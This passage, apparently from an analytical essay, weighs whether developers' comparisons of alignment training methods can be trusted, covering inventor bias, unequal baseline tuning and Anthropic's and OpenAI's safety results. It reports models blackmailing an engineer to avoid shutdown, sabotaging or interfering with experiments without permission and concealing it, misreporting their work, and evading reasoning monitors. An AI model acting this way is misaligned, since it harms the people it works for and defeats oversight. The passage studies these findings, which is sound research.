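The team discusses four explanations for such drops, including that inventors may choose a test that suits their method, or may keep changing the method until it does well on the test they have. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) compares this repeated changing to a data leak, because the inventors use the same data to build the method and to judge it. It argues that an inventor's own evaluation should normally count as provisional.

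The remaining explanations don't involve favouritism. Outsiders may run a method less skilfully than its inventors would, and Nießl and colleagues admit that they may have chosen poor settings. A method may also be meant for a different kind of problem from the one it is tested on. NEMO can handle patients with missing measurements, but the PINSPlus design had no such patients, so this ability gave it no advantage. Similarly, a training method devised to prevent sabotage might do poorly on a test of whether models flatter their users, even if its developer reported the original result fairly.

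Inventors also suspect a programming error and look for it when their own method does badly, but they tend to accept bad results from a competing method because they expected them. Boulesteix and colleagues described this in 2013, and Buchka and colleagues repeated it in 2021.

Suppose two methods are equally good, and 30% of first attempts at programming either one contain an error that lowers the score by 10 points. If each team finds and fixes every error in its own method but leaves those in the baseline, new methods will lead by an average of 3 points over many papers, even though nobody has misreported anything. The danger is greater when an error makes a model slightly worse without stopping the program, because nothing then forces the team to investigate.

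Nießl and colleagues did find one programming error that worked against a method's inventors. In the SFMEB paper, it inflated the scores of some competing methods but not SFMEB's own, so SFMEB's lead should have been larger than reported. This is weaker evidence against inventor bias than it seems, because SFMEB was winning anyway and its inventors had little reason to look for a mistake.

Unequal effort can have a similar effect even when the inventor doesn't favor either method. In a simulation, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave two equally good systems different numbers of attempts and reported the best score for each. The more attempts a system had, the more its best score exaggerated its quality on average. An inventor who has spent a year improving a method has usually made many more attempts with it than with the baseline.

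University researchers also need to publish. Boulesteix (2015) writes in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research* that as long as journals reject sound work because a new method isn't vastly superior, researchers, possibly including herself, will have to be somewhat too optimistic. An AI company can use a good method without publishing it, so this pressure may be stronger in universities.

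Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, apply the argument to machine learning. They write that most comparisons of methods appear in papers that introduce a new one and are usually biased in its favour, though they don't believe individuals cause this bias deliberately. One of their examples is deep reinforcement learning, the family of techniques that includes PPO, where differences in seeds, settings and code all made baseline results difficult to reproduce.

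### Who counts as neutral

Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for a neutral comparison. Its main purpose must be the comparison itself, its authors must be reasonably neutral, and they must choose the methods, data and measures rationally. Someone who published one of the methods six months earlier would be a poor choice of author, while someone who had used several of them in consulting would be a better one. Herrmann and colleagues also treat knowing the new method much better than its competitors as a source of bias, so a team can fail to be neutral simply because it has more experience with one method.

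Readers can check whether an author invented a method, but they can't easily check for friendships, rivalries or old disagreements. Buchka and colleagues say they could not verify that the authors they classed as neutral were in fact neutral.

Neutral authors can also run a weak comparison. In Boulesteix and colleagues' survey, the median comparison used only five data sets, which they thought was probably too few because results vary so much from one data set to another. Neutral authors must still choose the data and settings, and Herrmann and colleagues cite a neutral study in which different reasonable choices could give almost any method almost any rank. They also tend to apply every method in a standard way, which can underrate a method that works best when the user adapts it to the problem.

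The case for this view also needs some caution by its own standards. Boulesteix co-wrote the 2013 survey, the study of pairs, the cross-design experiment and the position paper on machine learning, so she and her colleagues have a thesis to defend, much as an inventor has a method to defend. Two other groups, Norel and colleagues and Intharah and colleagues, independently found similar patterns, but neither followed the same pairs from inventors' papers to neutral ones.

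### Whether selling adds to inventing

People who worry mainly about companies can accept this and still argue that commercial interest makes the bias worse. Oostrom's finding that sponsor effects were larger for drugs with bigger markets supports this view, since there is no clear reason why pride in an invention should grow with its market. A company may also have more control than a university over which results its researchers publish.

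The surveys of computational methods can't show whether commercial interest adds to inventors' bias. Buchka and colleagues do not report separate results for inventors with something to sell. Even if they did, comparing win rates would reveal little, because 18 of 19 inventors, or 68 of 69, already report a win. Commercial interest can hardly push the rate any higher, so its effect would have to appear in the size of the winning margins.

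To separate the two influences, researchers would need the inventor, a rival company and a neutral group to test the same method with the same starting model, data and measures. Suppose a company reports that its new method beats the baseline by 12 points, and the neutral group finds a lead of 4. The extra 8 points could come from inventing the method, selling models trained with it, or both. Researchers would have to collect many such cases and compare companies with university inventors. If university inventors also exceeded the neutral result by an average of 8 points, selling would seem to add nothing. If the average were 3, selling might account for the other 5.

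Tests by the rival company provide a further check. Ideally, the company would have invented neither method, so that it had a commercial reason to want a competitor's method to fail but no invention of its own to defend. If its results matched the neutral group's, that would be evidence against a strong effect of commercial interest on the results. OpenAI's disappointing test of synthetic document training is only one part of such a comparison, because a neutral group would have to repeat it on the same models.

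A neutral group may also not know how to run the new method properly, in which case its lower result will look like exaggeration by the inventor. Nießl and colleagues suggest involving a method's authors in later comparisons or asking them to check that the new team has set it up correctly. For a new alignment training method, the developer's own staff may be the only people who know how to do that.

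## The view that developers' comparisons deserve weight

The people who devise a training method usually know best how to run it, and a company that uses the method to train its products has a reason to find out whether it works. On this view, readers who heavily discount developers' comparisons disregard some of the best evidence they have.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, argues that the company's internal measurements have been good enough to guide its work, though he doesn't ask outsiders to take the company's word for anything. The main measurement is automated auditing, in which one language model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Leike calls this method very imperfect, but it guided Anthropic's fixes during 2025. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, behaved much better than the models from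 May.

### The argument from a company's own use

An AI company that picks the wrong training method suffers some of the consequences itself. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. Training a flagship model on the wrong data is a much bigger risk to the company than publishing a flattering comparison, so the decision is good evidence that Anthropic believed its own results. University teams rarely have to take a similar risk on their methods.

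Adoption by a competitor is even better evidence. Google DeepMind's researchers had no reason to make Anthropic look good, but they adapted a related method to Gemini 3 Flash.

The strength of this argument depends on how quickly a mistake shows. If a method makes a model worse at programming, customers will probably complain within weeks. But a slight tendency to sabotage may go unnoticed for years, and the harm may fall mostly on other people. A company's use of a method is therefore better evidence that the method keeps a model helpful than that it prevents rare and serious misbehaviour. Its use also doesn't show how large the method's advantage is, since a company will adopt a slightly better method if it costs no more.

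### The comparisons in *Teaching Claude Why*

The study began with a failure in Anthropic's own products. In staged tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, as did other companies' models. Kutasov and colleagues measured such misbehaviour with three "honeypots", situations that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The main figure is Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across the three.

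The team first used Claude to write tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and trained the model on about 10,000 conversations in which it resisted the temptation to misbehave. This helped surprisingly little, even though every example showed the right behaviour. The team then had the model write its answers with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect established rules, and deleted the instruction before training. These answers discussed ethics more often, and the model learned to answer that way without the instruction.

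Finally, the team tried a different kind of conversation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows the results. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model declines the bait | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios in which it also reasons about its values | about 30 million | about 3% |
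| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations are the most interesting because they look so little like the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model only discusses it. Yet training on 3 million tokens of them worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misbehaviour on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

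The team also tried training on synthetic documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should think and behave, and others were stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large collection of both cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they cover only the blackmail test and come from models that started at an earlier stage of training. An appendix gives a weaker result, from over 60% to 25%, for a collection of more than 300 million tokens.

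### What an outsider could have missed

Anthropic made the advice conversations in several steps. In the last step, Claude compared each answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When the team left out this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

If an outside group had tested the method from a short description that didn't mention the rewriting, it would have found a rate close to the original 22% and concluded that advice conversations barely work. It would have been badly wrong despite having no stake in the result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other organisations may find that details matter in ways the post doesn't document.

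But this argument also weakens the developer's case. If one step can take a method from 19% to 1%, a baseline that looks poor may be only one undiscovered step away from a much better result, and the developer had little reason to look for that step.

Few outsiders can check whether an improvement survives the rest of a company's training. After SFT, companies usually put a model through a lot of reinforcement learning, which could undo earlier gains. Anthropic's team tested this with four versions of a small Haiku-class model, three of which had trained on documents about the constitution. The benefit of the documents persisted after all four versions went through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

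Companies can also trace a problem to data that nobody else can see. Leike writes that his colleagues found and removed a dataset that had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect it was being tested.

The finished products are the evidence that most needs a company's resources, but they show less about individual training methods than the small experiments do. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the honeypots, but Anthropic had also improved its other training data, its reinforcement learning tasks and its rewards, so the score can't show how much any one change contributed. The small experiments can, because the team changed one thing at a time.

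### Which parts of the study earn trust

A developer that only wanted to advertise a method would have little reason to test which parts of it matter. Kutasov and colleagues did this with ablations, experiments that remove one component. When they removed the step in which Claude rewrote users' questions, the rate rose only from about 1% to 2%, within the error bars, and they reported that the step had made little difference. They also repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 conversations in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of examples didn't explain the differences between datasets.

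A finding that reflects badly on products Anthropic was selling is more persuasive. Training on scenarios similar to the honeypots lowered the honeypot scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the automated audits, which the training data didn't resemble. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 partly on such scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 did, so the team was in effect telling readers not to take a very good score at face value.

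Leike's essay presents the same score more favourably. He writes that this kind of misbehaviour fell to essentially zero with Sonnet 4.5 and has stayed there, and he cites this as an example of how effective simple fixes are. Leike also co-wrote *Teaching Claude Why*, so the two accounts don't come from rival groups. But someone who read only the essay would have been too impressed with Sonnet 4.5.

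Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring 0% on their current tests doesn't guarantee safety, that they ran most experiments on smaller models, and that they don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than conversations about it. They call replication by other laboratories essential. These statements are welcome, but a company risks little by making them, so they deserve less credit than an experiment that could have produced a result unfavorable to the company.

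Other features give outsiders less reason to trust the results. Anthropic devised the tests, wrote the constitution and has not released the trained models. The appendix includes many of the prompts used to create the data, so another team could try the method on a different model but not repeat the original experiments.

The text does not give the number of training seeds or specify whether the error bars it mentions come from retraining the model or from testing one trained model many times. The gap between 19% and 1% is probably too large to be luck, but the drop from 22% to 15% is harder to judge.

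The honeypots also played a part in developing the method, so they weren't a held-out test in the strict sense. The team calls them held out because the later training data didn't resemble them. But honeypot scores were its main way of comparing versions of the data, and it says that trying many versions was among the most important parts of the work. The 3% in the table, for example, is the result for the best of at least seven instructions, so it probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

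The introduction presents the findings more favourably than the results section does. It says the advice conversations reduced misbehaviour "to zero", while the detailed results imply about 1%. It also describes the benefit of adding tool definitions to the reinforcement learning tasks as substantial, while the results section calls it "small but significant". These slips are minor, but both favour the method, and they resemble the gap between results and conclusions that the Cochrane team found in sponsored drug trials.

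A reader can reasonably give different weight to different claims in the same post. The lessons of the drug trials apply more to the claim that the training produced "a far safer model", which is about a product, than to the choice between datasets. The post's title suggests that the researchers also had an idea to defend, and working for a developer doesn't remove an inventor's bias.

### A comparison that outsiders can repeat

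*Model Spec Midtraining* came out three days earlier and is much easier to check. Li and colleagues published their code, stated their number of seeds, and used models from the Qwen and Llama families, which anyone can download. A sceptic who thinks they handicapped the baseline can train a better one and compare the results.

One of their experiments would take fairly little compute to repeat, because it uses a model with only 8 billion parameters. The team trained two copies of Llama 3.1 on different documents. One set explained a preference for certain cheeses by the value of affordability, and the other explained the same preference by pro-American values. The team then trained both copies with identical SFT on conversations about cheese. The first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.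 Since the conversations were the same, the difference must have come from the documents.

Li and colleagues also tested an idea in which Anthropic has a stake. Anthropic's constitution relies heavily on explaining values, while OpenAI's equivalent relies more on rules. The team started with a short list of rules and extended it with either explanations or more detailed rules. Both versions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B twisted rules this way in 20% of cases with the short list, 12% with extra rules and 2% with explanations. The result supports Anthropic's approach, but the team also reported that the competing approach worked.

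Li and colleagues built the baselines themselves, so their comparison isn't neutral even though the code is open. They report that their method can match a baseline with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data, but that figure excludes the 41 million tokens of documents that only the new method receives. Readers can at least find these weaknesses and test whether they matter.

The two studies support each other to some extent, since both found that documents about a model's principles improve its later behaviour. But they aren't independent confirmation, because Jon Kutasov, the first author of *Teaching Claude Why*, also helped to supervise *Model Spec Midtraining*.

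### Results that companies would rather not have

Anthropic's researchers continued to look for failures after reporting that they had largely fixed the blackmail problem. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) worked with a researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one scenario, a model working as a research agent at an AI company objects to an experiment it has to run. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on the honeypots, interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20. Both models told the team what they had done. All 240 transcripts from this scenario are public.

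This is useful evidence that Anthropic doesn't publish only good news about Claude. However, the worst behaviour came from a competitor's model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Lynch and colleagues warn against using such figures to rank models, partly because they developed the scenario by repeatedly testing it on a few models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so a result of 8 in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 22% to 61%.

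OpenAI provided a more expensive example in September 2026, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was more capable than its predecessors and that OpenAI had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

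Internal results had already affected OpenAI's plans that summer. The company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after a security incident. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it also tightened its alignment thresholds and delayed some larger training runs for longer. A company has more reason to make its tests accurate if it acts on bad results. OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its tests, so it presumably wants them to be right.

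OpenAI may have had other motives. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI announced the summer's pause days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were sufficient, and that both companies were preparing to go public. Looking cautious can be good for business. But scrapping a more capable model is an expensive way to look cautious, and releasing one that misled its users could have cost OpenAI even more.

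The decision is less informative about training methods. OpenAI compared two models that presumably differed in many ways, and the press reports don't identify which change in training made the newer one worse. Zeff also calls the cancellation a rare case. If most models pass, it could be because they are safe enough or because companies seldom set a demanding standard, and we can't tell which from a single failure.

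### What guides decisions and what gets published

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still distrust developers' papers. A company needs accurate evidence to choose its training methods, but it doesn't have to publish that evidence. With GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, the comparison behind the decision mattered a great deal to OpenAI, but the public learned about it mainly from a description of two kinds of failure.

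A company might run 20 comparisons in a year, in which its new methods beat their baselines by an average of 4 points. Its staff see all 20 results and choose methods sensibly. The company then publishes the five with the largest leads, which average 11 points. Every published figure is correct, but readers will think the company's methods are far better than they are.

Publications also serve purposes that internal reports don't, such as advertising. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for an earlier model in the series, advertises that model as the most intelligent and most aligned in the world. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a review on the forum LessWrong, objects that both OpenAI and Anthropic have drawn broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use. Such tests may still be adequate for the much narrower question of whether to fix a particular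 fault.

A reader's comment under Leike's essay raises a different worry, that the internal evidence may itself be wrong. Science corrects errors because separate groups make different mistakes. As companies hand more research to their own models, the same mistake can enter every stage with no one independent to catch it. *Teaching Claude Why* already depends on Claude to write the scenarios, answer them and improve the answers. A company that suffers from its own mistakes has a reason to look for them, but that won't help if everyone involved misses the same ones.

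Defenders can reply that internal and published evidence are hard to separate. The same researchers often produce both, and they want colleagues elsewhere to use their methods. If a method fails whenever another company tries it, its inventors will look careless or dishonest. Companies also publish unfavourable details about their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their written reasoning, at least when researchers told them to try. OpenAI (2026) also used the change log of the model's system card, its published safety report, to correct scores on a health test it had set up wrongly and to note updates to its alignment tests.

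The reply works best for methods that others can and do try. It is weaker for a method that depends on one company's private models and data, because a failure elsewhere could always be due to differences between the companies. The examples of openness also can't show how much remains unpublished, since a company could release several awkward findings a year and withhold fifty others.

An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a company publishes its comparisons selectively. The auditor would list every comparison that influenced the company's choice of training method over, say, two years, and note which ones it later published. If the published and unpublished comparisons had similar margins, readers could treat the company's papers as a fair sample of what its staff know. If the new method led by an average of 11 points in the published comparisons and 2 in the others,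 the critics would be right. The auditor could also check whether the company trained its next model with the method it had publicly recommended.

Outsiders can look for a weaker sign of candor without special access. Inventors of computational methods almost never report that their own method lost. If AI companies are more candid because they bear the consequences of their choices, they should regularly publish comparisons in which their own new method fails to beat the baseline.

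## Whether the baseline was tuned as hard as the new method

Researchers often try many settings for a new method, then compare its best result with a baseline run on default settings, as Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues point out in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024). The new method can win such a comparison without being better. The more sensitive the methods are to their settings, the more of a published lead uneven tuning could explain.

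### How settings alone can produce a winner

Mahadik and colleagues measured this for DPO. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with different combinations of learning rate and $\beta$. They then rated the results with Elo, a scale borrowed from chess, on which the gap between two ratings gives the chance that one side wins:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

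$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings of models $A$ and $B$, and a model wins when an LLM judge prefers its answer. Equal ratings give 50%.

At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 points apart, so the best would win 84.5% of comparisons with the worst. DPO's gain over the SFT model it started from was 176 points, or a 73.3% win rate. The choice of settings therefore mattered more than whether DPO was used, and with the worst settings, DPO made the model worse.

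Unequal tuning can make one of two equally good methods look better, as an invented example shows. Suppose each method has nine possible settings, which change the SFT model's rating by 176, 150, 120, 90, 60, 20, −20, −70 and −119 points. The developer tries all nine for the new method and reports the best, 176. For the baseline, the developer tries fewer settings, picked at random, and again reports the best.

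| Settings tried for the baseline | Baseline's best gain, on average | New method's apparent lead | Win rate at that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 131 | 68% |
| 2 | 106 | 70 | 60% |
| 3 | 133 | 43 | 56% |
| 9 | 176 | 0 | 50% |

When developers try only one setting for the baseline, a new method that is no better appears to win about two thirds of the time. Trying two more baseline settings removes most of this false advantage. The main concern is therefore a baseline run with a single setting, and a baseline that got, say, half as many tries as the new method is much less worrying.

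The 295-point gap is an extreme case, because no competent developer would knowingly give a baseline its worst settings, and a published default is usually better than a random pick. The gap also depends on the range searched, since a wider range would include worse settings. Mahadik and colleagues trained each combination with only one seed, so chance probably raised the best score and lowered the worst. However, several of the winning combinations were at the edge of the range, so even better ones may lie outside it.

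### Why copying published settings is not enough

A developer could take the baseline's settings from the paper that introduced it, but this is fair only if those settings also work well with a different model and different data.

Mahadik and colleagues tested the same nine combinations at every model size and found that the rankings often didn't carry over from one size to another. On chat tests, the ranking was similar at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and similar among the three larger sizes, but it tended to reverse between the two groups. Averaged over all eleven tests in the study, the best combination at 1.7 billion parameters was the worst at 4 billion.

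Changing the training data had a similar effect. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination on each preference dataset came last on the other. On the first dataset, the best $\beta$ was 0.01 at every size, a tenth of Rafailov and colleagues' default. The team compared only two datasets, so this study isn't enough to tell how often such reversals occur.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that identical settings guarantee a fair comparison. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five DPO datasets on several models and wrote that holding all training parameters constant allowed a fair comparison. If each dataset needs its own learning rate, their ranking partly reflects how well each dataset suited the rate they chose.

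Developers can reduce the cost of tuning a baseline by starting several short runs and finishing only the promising ones, which weakens cost as an excuse for poor tuning. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings after about 30% of training was already fairly close to the final one. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led at that stage also finished first.

### Twenty variants under the same settings

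Xiaoyi Li ran the largest comparison of DPO with its variants. Li tested every method with the same software, model family, data, optimizer and learning rate, so little besides the loss differed between runs. One part of the study covered DPO and 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, with five seeds per method.

None of the 19 variants was significantly better than plain DPO. Nineteen independent tests at the usual 5% level would have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by 19 to give a threshold of 0.26%. The top variant, ORPO, led DPO by 4.1 percentage points, but its p-value of 1.3% was above that threshold. The only significant difference was that SimPO scored 11.5 points lower than DPO.

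This is what readers would expect if most published improvements on DPO came from inventors' bias. But using the same settings for every method doesn't tune them all equally well, and SimPO may be the method most clearly disadvantaged here.

SimPO uses no reference model. For each pair of answers, it calculates $d$, the average log-probability per token of the better answer minus that of the worse one. Its loss is

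$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta d - \gamma)$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin by which the better answer should lead. DPO adds up log-probabilities over a whole answer, while SimPO averages them, which makes the numbers much smaller. SimPO therefore needs a much larger $\beta$.

Li writes that the variants ran with their published defaults, but this is not true of SimPO. Li set its β to 0.1, a normal value for DPO. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) used 2.0 and 2.5, and noted that 10 sometimes worked better. *Dr. SoW* (2024), by another team, searched values from 10 to 18.

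A pair of answers pushes on the model with a strength proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$. Meng and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$ for one of their models. The push then falls from 0.73 when the two answers are level ($d = 0$) to 0.27 when the better one leads by 1, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model still gets wrong. With Li's values, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the push falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so the model keeps training almost as hard on pairs it already gets right. *$\xi$-DPO* (2026), which analyses SimPO's loss, identifies this filtering effect as one reason why SimPO's results are so sensitive to $\beta$.

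SimPO might have done badly on this test even with better settings. Li measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and Meng and colleagues had already reported that SimPO can do badly on it. One of their models scored 46.3% before preference training, 38.7% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO. Still, Li's result is little evidence of how SimPO performs when used as its inventors recommend.

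The reversal between model sizes is also less clear than it appears. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and DPO 83.9% when answers had to be in an exact format. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, DPO led with 85.0% and SimPO came fourth of five with 81.0%. Li acknowledges that formatting contributed to the reversal. Li also used one learning rate at every size, although Mahadik and colleagues found that the best rate for DPO varies with size. A fixed rate could therefore reverse a ranking that would stay the same if each method were tuned well at each size.

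The test of the 19 variants also had low statistical power, so it could easily miss real improvements. Li states that five seeds gave an 80% chance of detecting a one-point difference, but the reported results don't support this. Plain DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and a variant with the same spread would have needed a lead of about 6 points to pass the corrected threshold. ORPO's lead of 4.1 points would be valuable if it were real. "No significant winner" is therefore a fair summary of the experiment, but it doesn't establish Li's conclusion that the choice of loss hardly matters.

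Li's evidence is also about mathematics, and none of the tests measured whether a model deceives people or causes harm. The models trained on school mathematics problems, and the gap between five methods shrank from 19.3 points to 0.5 on a harder mathematics test. Li did disclose a software fault that had made many of the seeds ineffective, and released the code. The study cost about $705 in computing, so another team could afford to repeat it with proper tuning of each method.

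### A search for every method

Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, took that approach at Google. They compared 17 algorithms in more than 3,500 training runs. For each algorithm, they chose three settings and tried three values of each, which normally gave 27 combinations. The settings were the learning rate, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a third that depended on the algorithm. The team made these choices after long conversations with the methods' inventors.

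Five of the methods also appear in Li's test of variants. The table shows Li's scores relative to DPO and how often the larger of Spangher and colleagues' two judge models preferred each method's answers to the SFT model's.

| Method | Li: mathematics, points above or below DPO | Spangher and colleagues: summaries | Spangher and colleagues: helpfulness and harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 69% | 69% |
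| IPO | +2.6 | 69% | 51% |
| GPO | +1.2 | 64% | 49% |
| KTO | +0.7 | 57% | 59% |
| EXO | −2.2 | 51% | 48% |

Both studies suggest that the newer methods in this group don't reliably beat DPO. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to a prompt and rewards those that score above their average, did well in both. It had win rates of 75% and 68% in Spangher and colleagues' tests, and one version of it was the best method at 1.5 billion parameters in Li's.

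Li found no significant differences among these five methods, while Spangher and colleagues found a gap of 18 points or more between DPO and three of the others on helpfulness and harmlessness. Spangher and colleagues used 200 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points, and gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance. However, the studies tested slightly different versions of DPO, since Spangher and colleagues collected new preferences during training and Li used a fixed collection. Spangher and colleagues also did not test SimPO, so their results can't settle whether Li treated it unfairly.

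The search had weaknesses. Many of the best results used the lowest learning rate in the search, so a lower one might have changed the ranking. All the models had 2 billion parameters, and the judge was right only about 70% of the time. The first author had co-invented one of the 17 methods, DRO, though it performed well below the best methods. Even so, choosing a grid with the inventors' advice is a much better attempt at equal tuning than using one learning rate for every method.

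Developers sometimes tune the baselines as well as their own method. Meng and colleagues, who developed SimPO, warned that researchers may have underestimated the importance of tuning and ended up with weak baselines, so they tuned every method they compared. They tried four learning rates for each. They also listed 12 combinations of method-specific settings for SimPO, four times as many as the 3 for DPO but fewer than the 16 for an older method called SLiC-HF.

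Ahrabian and colleagues searched settings for both SimPO and DPO much more widely, using safety and helpfulness data. The search took about 86,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). With the best settings for each, the two methods were close. A reward model scored SimPO's answers higher in 51.1% of comparisons and DPO's higher in 47.5%. With settings at the 75th percentile, which are good but not the best, DPO won only 44.3% of comparisons.

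SimPO's main advantage in this experiment was that it was easier to tune. That helps a small team that can afford only a few runs, but it matters less to an AI company that will search thoroughly for the best settings before training a flagship model. A paper that reports one score for each method doesn't separate ease of tuning from performance after thorough tuning, so it may mislead both groups.

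### DPO against PPO

Doubts about tuning can leave a comparison unsettled for years, as happened with DPO and PPO. PPO has more parts that can go wrong than DPO, so the lower scores that Rafailov and colleagues reported for it in 2023 could be due to the algorithm or to how they ran it.

Xu and colleagues challenged the result in 2024 with a theoretical argument as well as experiments. In their example, a model can give three answers, and the preference data show only that the first is better than the second. DPO can reduce its loss to zero by never giving the second answer, even if the model then gives the first 10% of the time and the third, which nobody has rated, 90% of the time. PPO would avoid this because the reference model in this example never gives the third answer, and PPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model rules it out. The example shows that DPO can fail in a way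 that PPO avoids, but not how often this happens in practice.

Later that year, Hamish Ivison and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, described the results in his newsletter, Interconnects. With a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the team gained 2.9 points on their tests by giving DPO better preference data. Switching from DPO to PPO on the same data added another 1.2. People in industry had told Lambert privately that PPO could beat DPO by well over 5% on average, but didn't say on which tests.

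By 2024, two teams that had invented neither method had found an advantage for PPO, and one of them had also found that the data mattered more. A year later, Spangher and colleagues found an advantage for DPO instead. PPO's win rates were 58% and 59%, about 10 points below DPO's. They had searched settings for both methods, but a grid of three settings can miss something else that PPO needs. Their DPO also collected new preferences during training, which removes one of the usual differences between the two methods.

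Whether DPO beat PPO depended on the data, the version of each algorithm and the skill of the people who ran it, so one experiment could not settle the question. None of this shows that Rafailov and colleagues handicapped PPO.

### The same problem in pretraining

Pretraining researchers have had a very similar dispute about optimizers, the algorithms that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. AdamW has long been the standard optimizer, and inventors of alternatives have often reported that theirs train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

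In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten of these alternatives against a carefully tuned AdamW. For models of up to about half a billion parameters, they adjusted each optimizer's settings one at a time and repeated this until nothing improved. They found that many earlier papers had used a weak baseline. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only AdamW's learning rate in a widely copied recipe made training up to twice as fast, a gain as large as many that inventors had reported for their new optimizers.

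No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the tuned baseline, and at 1.2 billion parameters the speedup fell to about 1.1 times. Wen and colleagues also showed why using the same settings for every optimizer can be unfair. One optimizer, Lion, worked best with a weight decay (a setting that shrinks parameters during training) of about 0.6, while AdamW needed about 0.1, so any shared value would handicap at least one of them.

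A few months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) challenged the finding that the lead shrinks in larger models. Tuning a large model directly is expensive, so researchers usually tune small ones and extrapolate. Qiu and colleagues worked out how the best settings should change with model size for several new optimizers. With these rules, three of the optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, but their advantage quickly disappeared when the rules were wrong.

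Qiu and colleagues point out that a language model's loss falls so slowly as computing power grows that a 2% change in the loss can change the estimated amount of computing by 40%. Even slight undertuning can therefore create or hide a large speedup.

Retests of alignment training methods also need checking. Wen and colleagues made a strong case that developers' new methods had beaten a weak baseline, but the retest may have underrated those methods for larger models.

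### What equal tuning could mean

The simplest rule is to allow every method the same number of tuning attempts. Readers can check this easily, and it would prevent the worst cases, such as trying twenty settings for the new method and one for the baseline. But some methods need more tuning than others. Three attempts cover much of the useful range for a method with one sensitive setting, but very little for a method with four. The rule also leaves out earlier tuning. A baseline may start with a default that other teams found after hundreds of runs, and a new method's inventor may have made hundreds of attempts before the official count began. For methods based on training data, each draft of the data is also an attempt.

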